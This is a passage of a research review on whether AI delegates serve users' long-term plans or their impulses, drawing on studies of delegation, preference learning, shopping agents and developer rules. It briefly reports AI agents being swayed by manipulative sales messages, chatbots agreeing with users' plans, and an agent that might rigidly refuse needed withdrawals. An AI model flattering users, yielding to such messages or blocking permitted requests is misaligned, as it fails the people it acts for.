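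If this result carries over to patience, a chatbot that would pick the $108 when asked on its own might still agree with Ana that she deserves the $100 today. That is a guess, since the experiment involved generosity rather than delay, but it is a reason not to infer an adviser's influence from its answers to test questions.

### Thinking about AI in concrete terms

An older idea would also predict less patience around AI. In 2020, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek argued that people think about AI concretely, attending to how it does things rather than why. According to construal level theory, concrete thinking draws attention to secondary features of a choice, such as the delay, so an AI could make people less patient.

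This matches the direction of Li and colleagues' result but does not explain why the effect disappeared under some conditions, because people should think concretely about an AI whether it answers at once or after 15 seconds. The theory has also lost support since 2020. Calderon and colleagues found that distance barely changes how abstractly people think, though they did not test how people think about AI. We can therefore infer little about how near or far an AI feels from how concretely people think about it.

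Later research has looked more at the feelings and intentions that people attribute to AI. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022, *Bad News?*) found that customers resist unfavourable treatment less when it comes from an AI than from a person, and give an AI less credit for favourable treatment. Ana might therefore resent an AI less than she would resent Ben for refusing her the $100, and thank it less when the $108 arrives. However, she would have asked for this refusal herself, which makes it different from a company's bad offer.

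*Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Behavior*, a review chapter by Kim and Duhachek, covers work by Cian and Longoni on which recommendations people accept. People preferred algorithms for practical purchases but distrusted them for purchases meant for enjoyment, because they thought humans understood pleasure better. This could make it harder for AI to help people resist temptation. Present bias is weaker for money than for other rewards, so people may be most willing to take an AI's advice about savings, where they need it less, and least willing to take it about treats such as dessert.

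### Instructions given in advance

People who use an agent often have to say what they want before the moment of choice. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) suggested that acting through an agent might make people less fair because it puts them further from whoever they are dealing with. But it might also make them fairer, because they have to think through the possible situations ahead of time.

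The researchers used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other player rejects the offer. They also used a version in which a rejection is only symbolic. Participants who told an agent what to offer proposed fairer splits than those who dealt with the other player directly. In a second experiment, participants acting through an agent rejected unfair offers more often than those acting directly.

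In a third experiment, some participants had no agent and stated in advance how they would respond to each offer. They too accepted fewer unfair offers than people who decided on the spot. So deciding in advance, rather than using an agent, seems to explain the drop.

The game does not measure patience, because a player who turns down an unfair offer gets nothing later. The choice is a little like refusing the $100 only in that the player gives up money available now. Firmness also has a downside, since people who instructed an agent in a fourth experiment were less likely to reach any agreement with a counterpart who kept making unfair offers.

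A 2019 study by the same three researchers is more relevant to temptation. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* found that people cooperated more when they programmed self-driving cars than when they drove themselves. The researchers' explanation was that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected agents to make people more selfish, as earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested. Participants traded off their own rewards against other people's, not against their own future rewards, so we can't assume that programming a choice in advance would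 make a snack less tempting.

In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) used a game in which people give something up now to avoid a loss later. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player started with 40 coins and could pay up to 4 per round into a shared account. If the account reached 80, everyone kept their remaining coins. If it fell short, they had a 50 percent chance of losing them. If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player also ends up with 20 on average, so neither strategy has a higher expected payoff.

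In some of the 115 groups, people played for themselves, while in others each person programmed an agent to play for them. The number of permitted payments made a large difference.

- With three options (0, 2 or 4 coins), groups with agents paid in significantly more than the others, averaging 91.78 coins in the first game. They did not reach the target more often.
- With five options (0 to 4 coins), groups with agents did not pay in significantly more, and they reached the target less often than groups playing for themselves, 91 percent of which succeeded.

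Terrucha and colleagues attributed the failures to imprecise instructions that nobody could correct during the game. In an earlier experiment, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues had treated this rigidity as a strength, because people commit to a strategy before they see anyone else behave selfishly. An agent that Ana cannot overrule will wait for the $108, which helps her when she is tempted to take money sooner but hurts her when her rent is due.

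Other experiments found that people behaved worse when they acted through agents. In 2025, Köbis and colleagues reported that delegating to AI made people more dishonest. Terrucha and colleagues also cite several studies in which using machines encouraged selfishness or cheating, and one in which people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Han, Leibo and colleagues still list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

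These results are compatible if delegation can both move a decision away from the moment of temptation and give people someone or something else to blame. Which effect matters more for patience probably depends on the instruction. "Move $200 into savings on payday" commits Ana to a plan, while "Order me something nice" lets her have the cake without quite having chosen it. Students in Hagen and colleagues' study similarly preferred to let someone else pour the chocolate milk.

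### How patient people expect an AI to be

In an experiment on patience with an AI delegate, people would choose between smaller-sooner and larger-later options, then have the option of handing the same choices to an AI. Researchers would compare what people asked for in advance with what they asked for on the day. Existing studies each cover part of this. In *EconEvals* (2025), AI models choose for a user between $100 now and more money later, but no user takes part. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people give an AI agent written instructions or their past choices, but the agent chooses between lotteries. That design would suit a study of patience well, because Ana's written instructions would probably come from the planner and many of her past choices from the doer.

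*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this topic. The researchers asked 300 Americans for the smallest payment in 60 days that they would accept instead of 150 tokens in 30 days. Participants then predicted, for a bonus, what GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would answer on a user's behalf.

On average, participants wanted 300 tokens for themselves to wait the extra month, a premium of 100 percent. They predicted that the AI's answer would be 282 tokens, a premium of 88 percent, but it was 175, a premium of 17 percent. Participants thus expected the AI to be nearly as impatient as they were, even though people may say that AI relies on reason.

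The participants' own answers are a poor measure of patience, though. The 150 tokens were worth 15 cents, so many people may not have thought hard about the extra month. The hyperbolic formula can't produce an average above 300, because doubling the delay from 30 to 60 days can at most halve a payment's value, however large k is. Random answers between 150 and 400, the range from which the experimenters drew the later payment, would average 275. Carelessness could therefore explain part of the apparent impatience.

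For every 100 additional tokens participants demanded for themselves, they predicted that the AI would demand about 46 more. In a second experiment, people predicted other participants' answers instead, and the figure was 57. People thus projected their own impatience onto the AI, though somewhat less than onto other participants. He and colleagues found no sign that experience with AI improved the predictions.

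Such mistakes can lead people to delegate when they shouldn't. In He and colleagues' model, a user who delegates loses the square of the AI's error but may notice only part of it. Suppose Ana notices half of the error. She would lose 1 on average by guessing for herself, and studying the problem properly would be even worse for her.

- If the AI's error is 2.2, she thinks it is 1.1 and expects to lose 1.21. She guesses for herself and loses 1.
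- If a better AI has an error of 1.8, she thinks it is 0.9 and expects to lose 0.81. She delegates and loses 3.24.

The AI has improved and Ana is worse off, because the improvement was just large enough to win her over.

This model treats the user's own choice as the ideal, which a defender of the planner would dispute when the user is tempted. But both payments in the experiment were at least 30 days away, so the present-bias parameter β does not affect the choice between them. GPT-4o's extra patience therefore did not correct for present bias, and a user who really wanted the earlier tokens could fairly have complained.

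### Delegating to an AI or to a person

People are often reluctant to delegate to anyone. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same participants could delegate to an AI and to a person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms may be mostly a wish to keep control.

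In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found the same preference for AI in a moral decision. Their 5,639 participants could choose between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or leave the choice to a delegate. Each participant was offered only one delegate.

| Percentage who delegated | To an AI | To another participant |
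|---|---|---|
| First study, mostly students | 17.0 | 6.8 |
| Second study, representative samples in Germany and the US | 27.8 | 18.3 |

Handing over responsibility seems to be part of the appeal of delegating to an AI. In the second study, making the donation real instead of hypothetical raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 percent but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7 to 15.9 percent. People also rated AI as more capable of moral decisions when the donation was real and an AI was available to make it. Hüholt and Szech suspect that these people were persuading themselves to delegate. But when the students explained their decision in their own words, 44 percent of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, and only 19 percent mentioned handing over responsibility.

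Neither pair of experiments gave people a temptation to resist. The human delegate in the donation study was also an unknown participant with no special knowledge, so the AI was compared with a weak alternative. Ana would compare the AI with Ben, who knows her and whom she will see again.

That difference could help or hinder the AI. Kim and Duhachek's review describes experiments in which people disclosed sensitive information more readily to an AI than to a person, because they expected less judgment from it. Ana might admit to an AI that she has already broken her savings plan twice, and get more suitable help. But in another study the review covers, people returning a product were more likely to invent a defect when dealing with an AI than with a person, because they felt less guilty about lying to it. A delegate that releases the money in an emergency has to rely on Ana to report one,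 and she may find it easier to lie about overdue rent to an AI than to Ben.

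## Whether an AI delegate favours the user's plans or impulses

An AI delegate doesn't get to spend the $100, so it has no temptation of its own to take it instead of waiting for the $108 on Ana's behalf. But it may still take the $100 because Ana usually does, or because she tells it to on the day. Whether it favours Ana's plans over her impulses therefore depends mostly on whether it follows her instructions or her behaviour, and on the rules its developer has set.

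### Which human explanations apply to software

Two of the explanations for why Ben might be patient with Ana's money should also apply to an AI. If present bias covers only a person's own pleasures, or comes from cravings that other people don't feel, an AI should be free of it too. But even without temptation, Ben has ordinary preferences. He would rather have $108 than $100, and he doesn't mind waiting a week. Software has no such preferences until training or instructions supply them, so in the β–δ formula, removing temptation sets β to 1 but leaves δ unspecified.

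The distance account is that Ben waits because a week of someone else's time feels short to him. This is less relevant to an AI, because there is no reason to think that a week feels like anything to it. A model trained on human writing might still reproduce the pattern.

Benevolence carries over to AI most directly, since developers generally build assistants to do what users want. But a benevolent chooser is only as patient as he thinks the recipient is, so an AI that has learned that Ana is impatient should take the $100. Paternalism carries over indirectly, because the people who write a model's rules and rate its answers have views about what is good for users, and training can pass those views on to the model.

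A direct test would ask a model to choose between $100 today and $108 next week, first for itself and then for a user. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a less direct comparison. Twelve models chose between small sums at different dates, in some trials acting as an AI assistant and in others told to forget they were AI and act as a human being. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini reliably followed instructions to be more or less future-oriented, and both chose patiently in the AI role. But neither role involved a user who would receive the money, so the result doesn't show how a model chooses on someone's behalf.

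The best argument that an AI will favour Ana's plans over her impulses is that she may instruct it in advance, when she still wants the $108. Deciding early would give her the same advantage without an AI.

### Learning from what the user does

People won't write instructions for every choice, so a delegate will often have to infer what they want from their past behaviour. This can make the delegate less patient than the person it serves.

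Suppose an agent sees Ana take $100 today over $108 next week, and assumes that she discounts the future at a steady rate. Her choice implies that 108δ is less than 100, so the agent infers a weekly δ below 100/108, or 0.926. It then has to choose for her between $100 in four weeks and $108 in five. It compares

100δ⁴ with 108δ⁵

Dividing both by δ⁴ gives the original comparison, so it takes the $100. But Ana's impatience comes entirely from present bias (her β is 0.91 and her δ is 1), so she would wait if she were choosing a month ahead.

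The error grows with the delay. Ana needs $109.89 next week to give up $100 today. After watching enough of her choices, the agent would find this switching point and set her weekly δ at 0.91. If the later payment were ten weeks away, the agent would require about $257 (100/0.91¹⁰) to wait, while Ana would still accept anything over $109.89.

An agent that had seen only choices between two future payments would make the opposite mistake. It would infer a δ of 1 and wait for the $108 even on the day, which is what the planner wants. But shopping and spending records mostly show what people did on the day, so in practice an agent seems more likely to overestimate people's impatience.

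A better model would need both choices with an immediate payment and choices where both payments are delayed. Ana switches at $109.89 in the first kind and $100 in the second, and dividing the second amount by the first gives her β of 0.91. Someone must still decide whether the agent should use that β to predict what she will choose, or set β to 1 and choose what she planned.

| What the agent goes by | $100 today or $108 next week | $100 in four weeks or $108 in five |
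|---|---|---|
| Ana's latest instruction | $100 | $108 |
| Instructions she wrote a month earlier | $108 | $108 |
| Her choices on the day, assuming steady discounting | $100 | $100 |
| A β–δ model that predicts her choice | $100 | $108 |
| A β–δ model with β set to 1 | $108 | $108 |

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learning program that allows for present bias. They tested it on a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Over three trips, the walker ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, taking a long route to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. A program that ignores present bias infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the café, because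 a detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

They also showed the three trips to 50 people, 54 percent of whom thought that the walker preferred the café. Both figures are close to 50 percent, and the second is within its margin of error of 7 points either way. Three lunches are probably too few to tell whether the walker's choices reflected a preference or a lapse.

More data won't always settle the question, because a choice that looks like a lapse can have other causes. In another of their experiments, people who didn't know the walker's earlier choices or what the walker knew ranked mistaken beliefs and ordinary tastes above temptation as explanations. For example, the walker might have taken the long route because a noodle shop on it was usually open. Likewise, an agent that sees Ana buy a cake can't tell whether she gave in to temptation or had a birthday to celebrate.

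### When more use means less benefit

Time spent on an app can be as misleading as purchases. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which judges their happiness by time spent. They compared the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps, although the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away.

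In their model, each post or video has a probability p of hooking the user's impulsive side, in which case she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. If v is the average value of an item she wants and W is what the same time is worth elsewhere, a session that she would choose to start has, on average,

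items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

- If nothing hooks her (p = 0), she looks at 10 items and gains 5.
- If p is 0.8, she looks at 14 items and gains only 1.
- If p is 0.9, she would look at 19 items and lose 4. If she foresees this, she won't open the app at all.

Now suppose the content holds her interest for longer, so q rises to 0.95, and nothing hooks her. She looks at 20 items and gains 10. A platform that measures only session lengths can't tell this improvement from a rise in p until users start to quit.

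Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should ignore behaviour. A host can safely refill the salad bowl, and an agent can probably reorder Ana's printer paper based on her past purchases, but her purchases of crisps are poorer evidence of what she wants. Since present bias is weaker for money than for things people consume, learning from behaviour may also do less harm in a savings app than in a food delivery app.

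### Written instructions compared with past choices

An agent could use what Ana writes instead of what she does. *Should I State or Should I Show?* compares the two approaches for choices about risk. The researchers asked 267 American adults to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs. One agent had seen only the person's earlier choices, and the other had seen only the instructions.

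| What the agent knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Their 13 past choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Past choices did slightly better than the written instructions, and as few as two choices could match them. The last row suggests that words can convey nearly all the information in the choices, but that people struggle to find the right words. People also struggled to judge which agent served them better. When one agent was more accurate for them, 56 percent chose to rely on it, which is not significantly better than guessing.

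This way of scoring agents would be a problem for a study of patience, because the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person went on to choose. If the choice involved temptation, the highest score would go to the agent that best predicted when Ana would give in. An agent that helped her by keeping to her plan would lose points whenever she gave in. The researchers note that present bias would make it unclear which preferences an agent should match.

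When agents had both the instructions and the past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for GPT-5.4. If the same rates applied to patience, an agent running on Claude would keep to Ana's written plan about two-thirds of the time when her past behaviour contradicted it, and one running on GPT-5.4 about half the time.

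Those rates may not apply to Ana's case. People's instructions for lotteries probably conflicted with their choices because they explained themselves badly, while Ana may state her plan perfectly and still not follow it. The two models also faced partly different sets of conflicts. The researchers suggest that Claude follows instructions more often because Anthropic's training prioritises stated goals, but they did not test this.

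### Shopping agents and sales messages

An agent with no cravings can still respond to the messages that shops use to provoke cravings. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 AI models choose between pairs of similar products on a simulated shopping site. In some trials they added a line of text to one product, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a warning that it would be available only for the next hour. Thirty people chose between the same pairs.

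The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. A negative number in the first column means the chooser favoured the product it saw second.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | With added message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 |
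| o3 | 13 | 78 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people. That is true on average across all four features, but less clearly so for the messages, which in these trials swayed 9 of the 17 models less than they swayed people. Favouring a cheaper or better-rated product is also reasonable for an agent that knows nothing else about its user. The effect of order is harder to defend, because order has nothing to do with the product.

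The messages had a larger effect when the two products had the same price and rating, raising the chance of selection by 56 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53 for GPT-5. Averaged across models, all ten messages had a significant effect, including the one-hour warning. A shop that wants Ana to buy today may therefore influence her agent even though the agent has no fear of missing out. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to influence.

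Instructions helped a great deal in tests with six of the models, where a single sentence about the user mostly determined the choice. When the agent read that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, they had almost no effect. When it read that the user valued them highly, it followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings.

This suggests that a sentence from the planner could protect Ana against a sales page. But the models gave up almost everything else to satisfy these sentences. If Ana writes that she is trying to save, an agent like this might refuse the $100 even when her rent is due. A more careful instruction would include what she is saving for and which expenses should come first.

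### What developers' rules say

Developers also publish rules for how their models should handle requests that conflict with a user's longer-term interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, asks them to consider both what a user requests and the goals behind the request, and to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It asks them to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them."

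Suppose Ana has told Claude that she is saving for a deposit on a flat. On Friday she asks it to move $100 out of her savings for a concert, so her immediate desire conflicts with her final goal. Under the rules, Claude can voice concerns but should respect a user's decisions about her own life, so it would presumably remind her about the deposit and then move the money. If she had said nothing on Friday and left the decision to Claude, her goal of saving would count for more.

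Askell and colleagues also warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms their long-term ones. They want users to rely on Claude only in ways the users would endorse on reflection. That standard tends to favour the planner, because people usually reflect when nothing is tempting them. Schelling's doubt about who gets to judge such cases applies here too.

OpenAI publishes similar guidance, called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, emphasises the user's control. It says models should try to understand users' goals, offer critical feedback and help them "make their own best decisions", without steering them with an agenda. This guidance would also allow a reminder about the deposit. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so Ana could ask for a stricter or more indulgent assistant.

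Both companies rank instructions by who gives them, which might let Ana bind herself. In Anthropic's rules, an operator is the company or person who sets up an application, and a user is whoever talks to it. Operators can prevent users from changing certain behaviours. One person can be both, and Claude should treat that person according to their role in the conversation. So in January Ana could set up a savings assistant and instruct it to refuse withdrawals until March. If she asked as a user to withdraw money in February, the assistant might refuse.

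It is uncertain how well this would work. The rules give users some protections that operators can't remove, and Claude might decide that access to one's own money is one of them. Ana could also log in as the operator and delete the instruction, unless changes took effect only after a notice period.

These documents describe what developers intend, and Anthropic acknowledges in its own that Claude may not always behave as described. The rules also change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Model Spec has changed substantially since its first version in 2024. A delegate that respects Ana's plans this year may therefore treat them differently after an update, even if she changes nothing.

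### Approval and engagement

Training can pull a model away from its written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. Whether this favours the planner depends partly on when people give their ratings. Suppose an assistant persuades Ana to wait for the $108. If she rates the advice immediately, she compares the $100 she has given up with a later payment that feels worth only $98.30, and marks the advice down. If she rates it a week later, she has an extra $8 and may be grateful.

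Late ratings also have a weakness, because by the time Ana gives them she no longer feels how hard it was to wait. But a developer who collects only instant ratings gets only the doer's opinion.

It also matters who gives the ratings. Paid raters who judge other people's conversations don't share the user's craving, so they are in much the same position as Ben. The human experiments don't clearly predict what these raters would prefer. The raters might favour restraint, like the participants in Cologne who removed impatient options from other people's menus, or indulgence, like the people who picked ice cream for their friends.

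Maier and colleagues' chatbot mostly went along with people's plans, as one would expect if training had rewarded agreement, but their experiment didn't test the cause. Agreeing with a user also doesn't always favour her impulses, since an assistant that agrees with everything will praise Ana's savings plan in January as well as her concert ticket in February.

A delegate's choices may also change what its user wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people have several layers of preferences, from passing urges to lasting commitments, and that AI systems help to shape all of them. They cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak. Suppose an agent orders Ana a takeaway every Friday because she once ordered one three weeks in a row. She may come to look forward to it, and the agent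 may then learn from its own orders. After a year, nobody could easily tell whether the agent had found her preference or created it. Kanwal and Tran offer a framework rather than an experiment, so they don't show how often this happens.

Commercial incentives could add to these pressures. Kleinberg and colleagues left profit out of their model, but in the earlier example, a company that cared only about how long people stayed would raise p until users were about to quit. They reach that point when p is 5/6, or about 0.83, where the average session is 15 items long and the user's net gain is zero. The risk of losing users would therefore limit p only after nearly all the benefit to them was gone.

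There is little direct evidence on how such incentives affect AI delegates. Ana may hardly look at an agent that pays her bills, so its owner, unlike a feed's, gains nothing by holding her attention. A monthly subscription might even favour her plans over her impulses, if she decides whether to renew by looking back over her savings. But a commission on each purchase would give the owner a reason to want her to buy today. She might not notice the effect, because an agent that bought too much could cite her past purchases as the reason.

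## Surveys and trials of what users want from an assistant

Users seem to want help with their long-run plans more than they want to be held to them. In surveys and experiments, people accepted a good deal of help from AI but often preferred to make the final decision themselves, and they were less satisfied with an assistant that put accuracy above agreement. In one large trial, people valued recommendations based on their ideals but were less likely to choose them. None of the researchers asked users whether an AI delegate should keep to a plan after the user has changed their mind, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

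Each method also reaches people at a different moment. Surveys usually question them when nothing is tempting them, so the answers mostly reflect the planner's preferences. An experiment can record a choice made on the spot, and a trial lasting several days can show whether people keep using a system that restrains them.

### How much people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The 45 scenarios written for the study covered nine areas of life, and each person rated one scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

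| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none | Wanted AI to do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10% | 21% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 19% | 17% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 32% | 10% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16% | 15% |

Personal finance is the closest of these to Ana's choice between $100 and $108. The average answer was typical, but more people than usual gave one of the two extreme answers, so a savings agent that suits one customer could be unacceptable to another.

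People who wanted at least some help typically wanted what Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the task while the person stays involved or approves the important decisions. For example, one participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any.

The evidence for that label is weaker than it sounds, because only 8.8 percent of the answers included an explicit request for review, approval or a final say. Requests for the AI to help or collaborate (66 percent) or to carry out the task itself (48 percent) were far more common, and 26 percent of the answers included both. But the question was open-ended, and someone who assumes they can cancel a booking may not think to mention it.

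The timing of approval matters for a plan that requires patience. If an agent asks Ana on payday whether to move $200 into savings, the decision falls to her as doer, whereas if she approves a year of transfers in January, she decides as planner. Both arrangements count as bounded autonomy, and Wheeler and colleagues did not ask which one people would prefer.

People also wanted less automation when they worried that it would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. The link was modest, at 0.08 points less automation for each extra point of worry on a five-point scale, compared with 0.47 points more for each extra point of trust in the AI. Someone who takes pride in her self-control might object that a savings agent would make her life less fulfilling, even if it saved more than she would.

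### Keeping control at a cost

Survey answers about imaginary agents cost nothing. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people try three kinds of help before saying which they preferred. The participants played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The same AI model helped in a different way in each game:

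- As an adviser, it proposed a move that the player could change or ignore.
- As a coach, it commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also refuse the help on any turn. Afterwards, 44 percent said they would want the adviser if they played again, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no AI.

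Groups with access to the delegate did best, capturing about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups without AI. The gain was 3 points with the coach and 1 point with the adviser. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to players often changing or ignoring good advice.

That result is only suggestive, because the delegate's advantage was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10) and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice but did not hinder the delegate.

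It also isn't clear that people who preferred the adviser were making a mistake. An individual player gained only about 3 points from access to the delegate, which was not significant. Some of that gain came from better offers by other players. Someone who likes making her own moves could reasonably give up that much to keep doing so. The instructions also didn't mention that the AI outperformed people at this game.

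People can be more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants knew that recommendations from an algorithm and from a person were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm's recommendations 66 percent of the time, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them. But the adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. A savings agent with an override might have the same problem. Ana would sign up in January because she could override the agent, but she could then also spend the money on payday.

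### A delegate that speaks for its user later

Some people may need a delegate most when they can no longer instruct it. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, held four workshops in which 15 people, aged 41 to 68, trained an AI agent to speak for them about resuscitation in case they lost the capacity to decide. Participants first told the agent what they valued and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. For each of five medical scenarios, they then decided whether they would want resuscitation, and afterwards saw the agent's recommendation and reasons.

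Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87 percent). In nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds. The agent therefore matched their original decisions in only 56 cases (75 percent).

The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The agent's reasons may have helped people see what their own values implied, and one participant said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. Or people may have deferred to a fluent argument. Either way, an agent that can change its user's mind during training influences her wishes as well as recording them.

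Several participants hoped to record their wishes while they were lucid and wanted the agent to stick to them. Some wanted it to defend those wishes if relatives objected. One man recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death, but that he told the doctor something else in the panic of her final hours.

Others pointed out that wishes change. Parents of young children and people whose children had grown up had different reasons for wanting to live longer. One woman liked the idea of an agent that would accompany her through life, but she worried about letting it keep learning and preferred the stability of a fixed legal document. Some participants also wanted a doctor or relative to take final responsibility.

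These participants came closer than any others in these studies to asking for a delegate that would hold to an earlier plan. But they mostly wanted protection from other people's decisions when they could not speak for themselves. Someone who tries to order a takeaway at midnight, against her earlier plan, can still speak for herself and may insist that the plan no longer applies.

### Recommendations based on people's ideals

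Recommendation systems offer more direct evidence on long-run wishes, because researchers can build one version that serves people's impulses and another that serves their ideals. The philosophical paper *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that systems that rely on behaviour serve people's second-order desires poorly. These are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting to prefer serious news to gossip.

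The largest of these trials is Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues' *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). The researchers first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both preferences from a person's reactions to other articles.

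In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received one recommendation, which was either the article they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or a random one. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two options differed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale, and all the differences are significant.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
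|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Before reading the article, people who received the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19 percent more per month for the service.

Sixty percent of people preferred an article that the researchers would pick at random from a set of ten to the recommended article, which best matched their ideals. Everyone then had to read the recommended article anyway, which makes this last step more like having a delegate than an adviser. People felt better off afterwards even though they enjoyed the article less.

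However, each person read only one article in one sitting, so the trial can't show whether people would keep using a service that regularly recommended less enjoyable articles. The ratings may also partly reflect what people think they should say, since the ideal recommendations included more personal finance tips and fewer paternity scandals, and few people like to admit that they prefer reading about scandals.

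People's stated preferences don't always conflict with what holds their attention. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected to maximise engagement with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

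Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose to the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to users' stated preferences except on politics, where it was a poor one.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what each user said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. So reflection doesn't necessarily make people fair-minded, and an agent that follows someone's considered wishes will also act on the prejudices she still holds after reflection.

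### Smaller trials since then

People may find it easier to apply their ideals when they choose news for someone else. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. When they built a feed for an imaginary person, its content was of higher quality than that of a feed designed to maximise engagement, and they found it more satisfying. The study excluded people who showed no gap between what they said and did, and it asked participants to consider values explicitly, so it can't show how common the gap is or that choosing for someone else closes it.

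Another approach is to interview people about what they want and then build the feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 percent preferred the feed based on an AI-led interview, 29 percent preferred the alternative and 23 percent had no preference. Software can also infer long-run goals by observing what people do. In a week-long test with 14 people in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), software inferred their goals from screenshots of their computer use. Participants rated 80 percent of its descriptions at least 1 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to 3. However, a week is too short to show that a goal will last, and people may readily accept a flattering account of their goals.

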